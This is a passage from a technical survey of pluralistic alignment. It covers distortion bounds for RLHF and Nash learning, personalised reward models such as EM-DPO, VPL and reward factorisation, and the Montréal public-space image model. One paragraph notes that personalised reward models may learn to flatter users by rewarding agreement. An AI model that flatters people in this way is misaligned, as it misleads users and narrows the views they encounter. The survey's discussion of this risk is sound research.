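For example, suppose η = 10 and there are many outputs. About 4.8% of people value one special output at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value the special output at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When the special output is in a pair, the small group almost always votes for it, and the rest vote against it slightly more than half the time. These votes balance, so the pair splits exactly 50–50, as does every pair without the special output. The special output therefore can't be identified from the votes, even though its average value is five times that of any other.

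The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. Once someone is almost certain to pick one side, caring ten times as much barely changes their vote, so votes reflect strength of feeling only while choices are noisy. In the X, Y, Z example, if people always pick the option they value more, X beats Y by 80–20. With η = 1 on the table's 0–10 scale, X wins by only 50.7–49.3, and with η = 0.5, Y wins narrowly.

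#### Nash learning's guarantee

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible bound, $D(\eta)$, and the proof is short. For any two outputs $x$ and $y$ with average values $W(x)$ and $W(y)$, they show that

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,W(x)-\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,W(y)$$

The Nash solution wins at least half the time against every permitted model, including the one with the highest average value. Put the Nash solution in place of $x$ and that best model in place of $y$. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the right-hand side must be too. Rearranging gives

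$$\frac{W(\text{best})}{W(\text{Nash})}\;\le\;\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-1/2}=D(\eta)$$

The guarantee holds for any reference model, any limit on moving away from it, and any way of sampling the comparison pairs.

The table compares it with the bound they prove for RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The second column shows how often a person picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0.

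| η | Picks the better output | Nash learning | RLHF, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true worst case for RLHF lies between the two columns. When η is large, it is at least about η, which is roughly twice the Nash figure.

#### How RLHF can fail much more badly

With a reference model that the trained model must stay close to, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. DPO has the same problem, because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. The proof uses three outputs, and one can put numbers to it with η = 10:

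| Output | Value to 9,997 people in 10,000 | Value to the other 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| **c** | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 |

Suppose c appears in the comparison set 10,000 times as often as a or b. Nearly every comparison involving a or b is then against c, and both almost always lose. But b loses slightly less often because three people strongly prefer it, so b gets a higher reward than a.

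This does no harm if the model can produce c. But suppose the reference model produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. If training is free enough to move the model between a and b, it settles on b, which is worth about 330 times less on average. This happens because the reward model ranks b above a, even though it is accurate about the output that raters saw most.

The example depends on an extreme mismatch between the outputs people compare and the ones the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged this and left open what happens when the two match.

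#### The reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in 2026 in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The team studied RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can get, and found that in a representative case its distortion grows in proportion to η × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B measures the mismatch between the comparison set and the reference model's output. It is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which any output can be more common in one than in the other. If that factor is 20, B is about 3, and if it is 1,000, B is about 7. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is proportional to η, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

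The two results are compatible. The mismatch explains why RLHF can do exponentially worse than Nash learning, but *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer who wants a good average therefore has reason to collect votes on the reference model's own outputs, and to be wary of training on a public dataset of other models' answers.

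It is also in tension with the advice to show raters deliberately varied options, because adding many answers that the reference model rarely gives increases the mismatch. But the loss grows with the logarithm of the mismatch, so moderate variety should increase the loss only slightly.

Neither paper estimates how large the loss is for real people and real models. A rule that is "optimal up to a constant" can still be off by a factor of two or more. A good average can also leave a minority badly off. Always producing X gives an average of 6.6 when the best possible is 6.8, a ratio of only 1.03, but members of N get 1 instead of the 4 they would get from Y.

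### The limits of repairing DPO

Shirali and colleagues show why it is hard to correct DPO's loss so that it optimises for the average. DPO converts a vote share into a score gap as if one person had cast all the votes. With η = 1, X gets 50.7% of the vote against Y, which DPO converts to a gap of 0.03 in favour of X. The real average gap is 0.2 in favour of Y (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5).

If the data links each comparison to another by the same person, the developer can estimate how much people differ and partly correct the loss. Shirali and colleagues also found a loss that recovers the average exactly, provided that every type of person judges every pair. Its serious drawback is that it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree.

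The Bradley–Terry formula shows why agreement is so informative. Take five people in the population's proportions, four from M and one from N, and ask them all to choose between X and Y. The odds that all five pick X, rather than all five picking Y, are

$$e^{0.5}\times e^{0.5}\times e^{0.5}\times e^{0.5}\times e^{-3}=e^{-1}$$

The exponent, −1, is the sum of the five people's gaps, and dividing by five gives the correct average of −0.2. But all five agree only 2.6% of the time, so this method would discard more than 97% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the discarded data and still guarantee the right answer. They conclude that developers who want both accuracy and efficiency have to train individual reward models, which takes more computing and storage.

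#### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, get round the problem by making an assumption about people. They assume that tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every output, people above the average are balanced by people equally far below it. The majority then always prefers the output with the higher average value, so a reward model only has to get the direction of each majority right. Instead of the logistic loss, they minimise

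$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sign}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,v\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

where $v$ is +1 if the rater chose $y_1$ and −1 if the rater chose $y_2$. Only the order of the two scores matters, not the size of the gap.

The ordinary loss can be biased even when tastes are symmetric. For reward models that are weighted sums of features, and under an assumption about how those features vary, Aouad and colleagues show that the loss gives more influence to people whose choices are uncertain. On a single pair, someone whose rewards for the two outputs differ by 3 has less than a fifth of the influence of someone who is indifferent. The sign estimator removes this bias.

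They tested it on simulated people modelled on real users, without requiring symmetry. The learned rewards disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, down from 12% with standard training. The method doesn't need rater IDs, but it needs more data for a precise answer. The proven rate implies that halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, whereas four times is usual in statistics. The method recovers only the order of the outputs or, for rewards based on features, the features' relative weights, so the developer has to set the overall scale of the rewards separately.

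The assumption of symmetry fails in the cases that cause most concern. Aouad and colleagues open with an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer an option, valuing it at +1, and 30% strongly oppose it, valuing it at −3 or lower. The average is negative, but standard training favours the option. The sign estimator would too, because the option still wins about 52% of the vote. The estimator would also choose X over Y in the example with M and N. It corrects a bias in how training combines many comparisons, but it can't detect that a minority has much stronger preferences.

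### Guarantees for each group

Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole, but not each group within it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the same bound, $D(\eta)$, to every group on a list that the developer writes in advance. The groups can overlap, since someone can be both over 65 and a wheelchair user. Training a separate model for every combination of ten such characteristics could require 1,024 models. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one lottery per group and combines the lotteries of all the groups a person belongs to. It needs only one vote per person. The number of votes required grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

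In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The votes were simulated from the ratings, so the ratings gave a direct measure of how much people valued what they got.

The method achieves this by serving different outputs to different groups, so it isn't a rule for one shared model. In the example, it could give X to M and Z to N, for an average of 7.6, which no shared output can match. With a shared model, the fairest mixture by this measure is 58% Y and 42% Z, and each group's best output is still worth 1.24 times what the group gets.

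If everyone must share a model, a developer can find out who gains and who loses before choosing one. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to calculate this when people's values are weighted sums of known features. They summarise a model's behaviour as a list of numbers, its "impact", which measures how far the model's choices favour each feature. A person's gain or loss from the model is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

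The developer can then maximise the average subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. Maximin is the special case with the strictest limit that some model can meet. Applied to M and N, a minimum for the worse-off group gives these results:

| Minimum for each group | Best mixture | M gets | N gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always Y | 7.5 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 50% Y, 50% Z | 6.25 | 5 | 6.0 |
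| 5.56 | 22% Y, 78% Z | 5.56 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

In the table, raising the minimum from 4 to 5 gives each member of N one more point and takes 1.25 points from each member of M, a group four times as large. A developer may still think the change is worthwhile.

If people might misreport their preferences to get a better result, the developer has fewer options. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a "random dictatorship", which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person, gives nobody a reason to lie. For M and N, it produces X 80% of the time and Z 20%, the same mixture that leaves both groups worse off than Y.

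## Models that answer differently for different people

In the example with groups M and N, serving X to M and Z to N gives each group its favourite. This kind of personalisation makes sense if people's tastes are stable, if the system can tell users apart, and if one person's output doesn't affect anyone else. The style of pictures people make for their own use can meet all three conditions. The design of a public square fails the last one, because a model could draw a leafy square for one resident and a paved one for another, but the city can build only one.

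Even where personalisation is appropriate, there may be little to gain. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the room for improvement as the gap between how well a shared model predicts a person's choices and how consistently that person chooses. For the five most active raters in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the majority label matched each rater's choices 81–87% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that people's consistency exceeds about 90%. If 90% is the limit, a perfect personal model would gain only 3–9 percentage points. In a dataset of simulated users, the match ranged from 33% to 93%, so personalisation could help some of those users far more.

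Researchers have tried three main designs. Each has to know which choices came from the same person, but not who that person is.

| Design | Data for training | Data from a new user |
|---|---|---|
| A model for each type of rater | Several choices per rater (32 in one experiment) | Enough choices to identify the type |
| A reward model with a hidden user variable | Several choices per rater | 2–8 choices |
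| Shared reward components with personal weights | Choices from many raters, ideally on the same pairs | 10–20 choices |

### A model for each type of rater

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that every rater belongs to one of $K$ unlabelled types. To find these types, their version of DPO, EM-DPO, first groups the raters roughly with a standard clustering algorithm, then alternates between two steps.

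The first step estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type. Let $\rho_k$ be the current estimate of the share of raters who are of type $k$, and let $P_k(c_{ij})$ be the probability that type $k$'s model gives to the $j$-th choice of rater $i$. The probability that the rater is of type $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\rho_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}$$

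The second step sets each $\rho_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all raters. It then trains the model for each type $k$ on all raters' comparisons, weighting rater $i$'s comparisons by $\gamma_{ik}$.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater. One picks the more colourful image 80% of the time and the other 30% of the time. A rater who picks the colourful image in three pairs out of four has an 84% probability of belonging to the first type (0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102, against 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019). In the next round of training, that rater's choices count 84% towards the first type's model and 16% towards the second's. With only one two-way choice per rater, these types would be much harder to separate, and some types would be impossible to separate.

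#### Combining the types by regret

If the system doesn't know a user's type, it needs one model that is reasonably good for all of them. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the model that minimises the largest regret, which is how much a type loses by not having its own model:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_k R_k(\pi),\qquad R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the model trained for type $k$, and $r_k$ is that type's reward, given by DPO's implied scores. The full objective also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

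For M and N, the regrets are:

| Output | M's regret | N's regret | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Y** | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| **Z** | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The best single output is Y. A mixture of 67% Y and 33% Z does better, with a regret of 1.33 for each group. Maximin produced Z 78% of the time. Regret also avoids one of maximin's problems, because adding a constant to all of N's values leaves N's regret unchanged. Regret still depends on the scale of the scores, so a type that chooses more consistently will seem to lose more.

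Calculating regret exactly at every step would take a lot of computation. The method used in the experiments instead trains for a few batches, measures each type's regret, and gives more weight to raters who probably belong to the types with the highest regret.

In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan by drawing answers from national polls. When they scored each country with the model that suited it best, EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy, against 73.0% for ordinary DPO. Training on the true country labels reached only 74.0%, so there was little to gain from separate models. Combining the types by regret made more difference, with a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

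The method needs a separate model for each type unless the models share parameters, and the developer must choose the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real tastes probably vary continuously and that the result can depend on the initial grouping.

### Inferring a hidden user variable

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that trying to personalise an ordinary reward model by adding the user's history to its input makes its judgements worse, because the model was not trained on such histories.

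Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a reward model whose scores can differ between users. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder turns several of a person's past choices into a short list of numbers, $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as input along with the request $x$ and the output $y$, and produces the score $r(x,y,z)$.

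The encoder produces a probability distribution for $z$, written $q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_u)$, where $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the set of user $u$'s choices. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_u)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over users and their comparisons. The first term is the ordinary logistic objective with $z$ added. The second keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a standard bell curve, $p(z)$, unless the user's choices justify moving it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates $z$, and nobody has to retrain the model.

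The scores for different users can be on very different scales, which disrupts the later reinforcement learning. Poddar and colleagues fix this by replacing each score with the predicted chance that the user would prefer the output to other outputs in the data, which is in effect a Borda score for that user.

In the main language test of VPL, half the simulated users preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. Given 2–8 choices from each user, VPL based on Llama-2-7B predicted preferences with 76% accuracy, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. But the researchers had removed the pairs on which users agreed. A standard model scores an answer the same way for every user, so on each remaining pair it had to be wrong for one of the two types and could hardly do better than 50% overall.

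#### When the model ignores the user

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL can learn to ignore $z$. The reward model can predict many choices from the outputs alone, and the penalty discourages an informative $z$. If each user supplies only a few noisy choices, training may give every user the same $z$. The model then uses a single reward for all users, which tends to favour the majority.

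They propose a simple check in which the developer reverses all of a user's choices to create an imaginary opposite user, then runs both sets of choices through the encoder. If $z$ hardly changes, the encoder has learned nothing about the user's taste. Their method trains the encoder to give the opposite user a mirror-image $z$, and makes two other changes to how the model represents and uses $z$.

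The table shows accuracy on simulated users with Llama-3.1-8B. The users cared about either helpfulness or honesty in the two-type test, and the four-type test added users who cared about truthfulness or following instructions.

| Reward model | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Kim and Kim's method | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four types, VPL gave every user the same $z$ at every penalty strength tested. With two types, $z$ varied between users in the run shown here, but accuracy was no better than the standard model's. A developer should therefore check both that $z$ varies and that it improves predictions.

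### Shared components with personal weights

Another approach gives each user $u$ a personal list of weights, $w_u$, over a few shared components. The user's reward is a weighted sum of these components, as in the earlier example of people who like or dislike greenery. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) both learn the components from data, so the developer doesn't have to name them in advance.

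Shenfeld and colleagues start from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds a few components that, weighted differently for each rater, approximately reproduce everyone's choices. Training then adjusts the components and the weights together, using the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights. Once the components are fixed, fitting a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression.

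The raters must differ in the tastes that matter for later users. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that the training population has to reveal those components of preference. If every rater likes muted colours equally, a model can't use their choices to separate a component for brightness from their other shared tastes, even if the raters vary widely in age and nationality.

#### Three choices from a new user

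Suppose an image model has two components, how painterly a picture looks and how bright its colours are. A new user's weights both start at zero. After each choice, the new weights are those that maximise the log-probability of the user's choices so far minus half the sum of the squared weights.

| The user's choice | What it implies if the user never slips | Estimated weights (painterly, bright) |
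|---|---|---|
| Picks the picture that is 2 points more painterly and equally bright | $w_1>0$ | 0.52, 0 |
| Picks the picture that is 2 points less bright and equally painterly | $w_2<0$ | 0.52, −0.52 |
| Picks the picture that is 1 point less painterly and 2 points less bright | $w_1<-2w_2$ | 0.39, −0.80 |

After two choices, the user seems to like painterly pictures about as much as they dislike bright ones. In the last choice, the user gives up some painterliness to avoid bright colours, so the estimated dislike of brightness grows.

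This changes the model's predictions. If one picture in a new pair is 2 points more painterly and 1 point brighter than the other, the predicted chance that the user picks it falls from 63% after two choices to 50% after three.

The weights are still very uncertain. Each has a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, compared with 1 before the first choice, so the user may not like painterly pictures at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for keeping only the best estimate and ignoring this uncertainty. Shenfeld and colleagues do use the uncertainty to choose questions. They ask about the pair whose predicted preference could still change the most. On simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

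They also compared this method with asking people what they want. Participants in PRISM had written their own instructions for a chatbot. With a language model as the judge, answers that followed those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while answers personalised from five simulated choices beat them 77% of the time.

### Results with real people

Most of these experiments used simulated users, whose tastes are unusually clear and consistent. Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set each volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%).

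That is encouraging, but the comparison can't separate personal taste from changes that nearly everyone would like. If most people prefer shorter answers, shortening every answer would also beat GPT-4o. A better control would be to show some volunteers an answer adapted to somebody else's weights.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, published a more direct test in November. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

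$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$$

Setting $\delta_u$ to zero for every user removes the personalisation and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This was done with real choices from 200 English-speaking users in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The model was also fitted to PRISM.

On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. The personal part added nothing measurable, since removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Users with at least 250 pairs did not benefit from it either. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even weights fitted to 50 choices did no better than the shared weights. On PRISM, the personal part also had no reliable benefit.

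A null result could mean that the method can't detect personal tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data to which they had added known tastes. For synthetic users with strong, conflicting tastes, a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. When the researchers added opposing preferences to PRISM's real answers, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences with this much data, but it might miss weak ones or tastes that its underlying reward model doesn't represent. The researchers tested only one reward model.

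Eldagla and colleagues also cast doubt on some earlier results. The code released with *LoRe* formatted preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. After they corrected this, *LoRe*'s accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

The best test with real raters found no benefit from personal weights for ordinary chatbot answers. The volunteer study may still have found a real effect, because its components came from traits chosen to contrast, such as concise and detailed answers, and people may have clearer preferences about those.

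Images are a more promising case, because the perception studies found a lot of private taste in judgements of abstract pictures. *Personalize at Test Time* (Hu, 2026) gives each user a set of weights over shared image scores, fitted to pairs the user has already judged. The resulting reward steers an image generator without retraining it. The method predicted about 77% of real users' held-out choices, and the images it produced matched individual preferences better. We can only tell how much of the 77% is due to personal weights by checking how well one shared score would predict the same choices.

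*Premier* (2026) instead learns a list of numbers for each user, which adjusts how the image generator interprets each word of the prompt. Training with the generator's ordinary loss alone made the pictures for different users look similar, so an image generator can evidently learn to ignore the user, as VPL can.

### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice. In October, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) introduced P3L, a method for such data, in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. They tested it on simulated driving and robot control, where people compare two recordings of behaviour.

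1. A network learns to summarise each recording as a list of numbers, $\phi$, without using any votes.
2. For every comparison, the method subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred one's.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which these differences vary. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since one person may like what another dislikes.
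4. A new user compares some recordings. Each direction gets a weight proportional to $e^{a_i}$, where $a_i$ is the average log-probability that direction $i$ gives to the user's choices.

The personal reward is the weighted sum of the directions, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot or car to maximise it. The new user can answer any number of questions.

The crowd's votes affect the directions PCA finds only by shifting the average difference. PCA measures how widely the differences spread, and reversing a vote only changes a difference's sign, so a −3 becomes a +3 and stays equally far from zero. If two equally large groups have opposite tastes, the average is close to zero. The directions then reflect how the recordings differ and hardly anything about what people like, and the preference comes from the new user's answers. This can work well when people care about the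 most obvious differences, but it could miss a subtle quality that matters a lot to them.

Kalra and colleagues also tested a version that uses rater IDs when learning to summarise the recordings. The table shows how accurately each method predicted new choices by simulated users, who each cared about a single goal.

| Task | One shared reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L with rater IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
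| Driving, three goals | 70% | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Reaching, four goals | 55% | 52% | 94% | 93% |
| Kitchen robot, two goals | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Kitchen robot, four goals | 55% | 52% | 72% | 78% |

Predicting choices was easier than acting on them. Anonymous votes were enough to predict many preferences, but the robot completed the user's preferred task much more often when training used rater IDs. In the kitchen with two goals, it did so 83% of the time with rater IDs and 33% without them. With four goals, the rates were 66% and 5%. The method hasn't yet been tested with real people or on a task of aesthetic judgement.

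### Objections to personalisation

A person's age, sex or nationality is a poor guide to their taste. In the earlier example of image A, which 70% of younger people and 40% of older people preferred, giving everyone A satisfies 55% of people. Giving A to the young and B to the old satisfies 65%, so more than a third still get the wrong image. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend using demographic labels to define a population and check how well a model serves it, without assuming that a group has one standard view. The personalisation designs described here don't need those labels, because they learn from a person's own choices.

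Learning from choices creates a different problem, since a system that knows little about a user will treat them like the majority. Suppose 90% of users like colourful images and 10% like plain ones, and each type picks its preferred kind 70% of the time. The system starts by giving a new user a 10% chance of belonging to the minority. One choice of a plain image raises this to 21%, two to 38% and three to 59%. People who like plain images sometimes pick colourful ones, so they need seven or eight choices on average before this estimate passes 50%, while the majority get suitable images from the start.

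Better questions can shorten that wait. Another way is to add a large shared pool of unlabelled responses to each user's few choices, as *PerSPL* (2026) does, then estimate which responses each user would like and train on those estimates too. *PerSPL* reports higher average accuracy than seven other methods on four benchmarks, including real choices from Reddit TL;DR and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A developer should still check accuracy separately for minority users, because estimated labels can repeat the model's early mistakes about them.

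A more serious worry is that personalisation may flatter people or isolate them. If someone tends to pick answers that agree with them, a personal reward model will learn to reward agreement, just as it learns to reward short sentences. Asking users whether they prefer the personalised answers can't detect this, since people who enjoy flattery will say yes. The 67% result from the volunteer study therefore isn't evidence against flattery, and it doesn't show how months of personalised answers would affect the range of views someone encounters.

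Dong and colleagues also found that some personalised reward models did up to 20% worse on standard tests of safety and reasoning. A sensible response is to personalise only matters of taste, such as tone, length or visual style, and use one shared standard for facts and safety. This protects against the clearest harms, but the boundary is sometimes unclear. For example, a gentle tone can make bad news easier to take in, but it can also leave someone thinking the news is good.

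Personalisation also requires personal data. Poddar and colleagues need no demographic details, and a system with shared components can discard a user's choices after calculating a few weights from them. Those weights can still be sensitive, because a strong preference for religious answers, for example, may reveal someone's faith. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on the user's own device and letting the user inspect or delete them. Training on anonymous votes protects the voters, but a new user still has to reveal some preferences to get a personal result.

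### Showing several views

A system can also serve a divided audience by giving everyone several options. If it offers X and Z side by side, each member of M can take X and each member of N can take Z. The average value is 7.6, the same as with perfect personalisation, and the system needs no information about the user. However, people have to spend time looking at both options.

Shapira, Xiong and Singh's *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* describes a way to generate such options from anonymous votes. A small set of reward models is trained so that, for any pair of outputs, the fraction of models that score the first higher matches the fraction of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer a leafy square to a paved one, about 60% of the reward models should give the leafy square a higher score. Each reward model leads to its own way of answering, and the system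 can show several answers when opinion is divided. Matching the votes on every pair doesn't guarantee that each reward model resembles a real person. For example, if 60% of people like trees and 60% like fountains, the separate votes don't show how many like both.

In text, one answer can set out several positions, which Wu and Bodhwani call Overton pluralism. Their example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An answer could present the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. The positions should be ones that people hold, so a long list of different opinions isn't necessarily a good answer. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism against human views, and none that examined it separately by country or social group.

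Seeing several pictures can also help residents plan a public square. They can discuss what they would gain or lose from a leafy design, a paved one and a compromise, although they will eventually have to settle on one.

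## Two projects followed from data to result

The Montréal public-space project and a sexism-detection project from August 2026 both began with unusually detailed records of how people disagreed, but then trained their models on a single winner per comparison. The Montréal model generates pictures, while the sexism detector predicts a judgement.

### Who decided what the Montréal model should value

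The Montréal researchers contacted 100 community organisations, including disability groups, faith groups and neighbourhood councils, and worked with 30 of them over two years. Residents with no link to such a group had little chance of taking part. *LIVS* and *The urban right to AI* describe who did what:

| Step | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming what matters | 28 workshop participants | 634 concepts |
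| Reducing the list | The researchers, then 18 workshop participants and 34 interviews | 35 criteria, then six |
| Writing prompts | 24 workshop participants, then GPT-4o | 440 prompts, then about 2,910 more |
| Comparing pictures | 18 raters | 35,510 comparisons for training |
| Testing the result | 25 workshop participants | 2,100 comparisons |

In the first workshops, participants looked at pairs of photographs of existing public spaces and described their reactions. The researchers merged the resulting concepts, and participants ranked them by importance and local relevance, so a concern that few people had mentioned could still be kept. The final criteria were accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Residents had more control at this step than at any later one, since developers usually choose the criteria themselves.

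The residents had less control over the prompts. Five groups wrote prompts, each with two or three residents along with a computer scientist and an urban architect. GPT-4o then used the workshop material to write 87% of the final set. Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model from 2023, generated up to 20 pictures for each prompt, and software kept the four that looked least alike.

The 18 raters each supplied nearly 2,000 training comparisons on average. The project instructed them to give their personal judgement, not an objective assessment, and to judge the space itself and ignore any people in it. The instruction to ignore people is hard to reconcile with the "diversity" criterion, which the project had defined partly as the representation of different demographic groups.

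### How three slider positions became one winner

Each screen showed two pictures and a random three of the six criteria, because people in a trial had found rating all six tiring. For each criterion, the rater moved a slider between −1 (the left picture is much better) and +1 (the right one is much better), with 0 as neutral.

DPO needs a winner and a loser, so the researchers reduced each slider position to "left" or "right" and let the majority of the criteria decide. Suppose a rater answers like this:

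| Criterion | Slider | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.2 | Left |
| Comfort | −0.1 | Left |
| Inclusivity | +0.9 | Right |

The left picture wins on two of the three criteria, so DPO treats it as the better picture overall. But the average slider position is +0.2, which favours the right picture. The rater slightly preferred the left picture on two criteria and strongly preferred the right on the third, and the conversion ignores the strength of each preference.

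The project took this majority across each resident's answers on the different criteria, not across residents. Two residents who disagreed about the same pair of pictures each contributed a separate label, so the project in effect pooled people's votes. It lost the disagreement among each resident's own answers.

The random draw of criteria could also change the winner. For example, someone might prefer the left picture on four of the six criteria and the right picture on the other two. Four of the 20 possible sets of three criteria contain both of the criteria that favour the right picture, so the label would be "right" 20% of the time, although the person's opinion never changed. Such errors average out over many similar pairs, but they make the labels noisier.

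*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a follow-up paper from June, describes training as using only the non-neutral preferences, so the number of comparisons that produced a winner may be lower than 35,510. Dropping neutral answers also changes how much each criterion influences the label. If a rater sees a difference in comfort but is neutral on inclusivity and diversity, comfort alone decides the label. Raters found inclusivity harder to judge from a picture and gave fewer definite answers about it than about comfort and invitingness. The trained model therefore probably reflects comfort more than inclusivity, although nobody chose to give comfort more weight.

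### Training the image model

Stable Diffusion XL makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Calculating the exact probability of a finished picture is impractical, so DPO for such models, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a substitute. It adds noise to the winning and losing pictures and measures how well the model predicts that noise. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is

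$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\big(e_\theta(y_w)-e_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big)-\big(e_\theta(y_l)-e_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $e_\theta(y)$ is the squared prediction error on picture $y$ for the model being trained, and $e_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same error for the reference model. The loss falls when the model's reconstructions improve more for winners than for losers, relative to the reference model it started from.

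The thesis gives β as 5,000, far above the 0.1 common for language models, because β here multiplies tiny differences in error. If the error on the winner falls by 0.0001 and the error on the loser rises by 0.0001, the expression inside σ is 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1.

Training on the full dataset took 1,500 steps of 64 comparisons each on a single graphics processor, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁸. That is 96,000 comparisons, or about 2.7 passes through the data if all 35,510 were used.

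### What people thought of the new pictures

After the model was tuned, participants compared its pictures with those from the original. *LIVS* reports 2,200 comparisons, of which 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 the original and about 1,100 neither. Those counts add up to 2,100, the total given in the thesis and the June paper. All three counts look rounded.

| Result | Comparisons | Share of 2,100 |
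|---|---|---|
| Tuned model preferred | 700 | 33.3% |
| Original preferred | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

When people had a preference, they chose the tuned model 70% of the time. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* gives a 95% confidence interval of 67–73%, but the calculation treats every comparison as independent. The comparisons came from 25 people, who each expressed a preference in about 40 of them. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers would increase the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 5, though the tuned model would still be clearly ahead.

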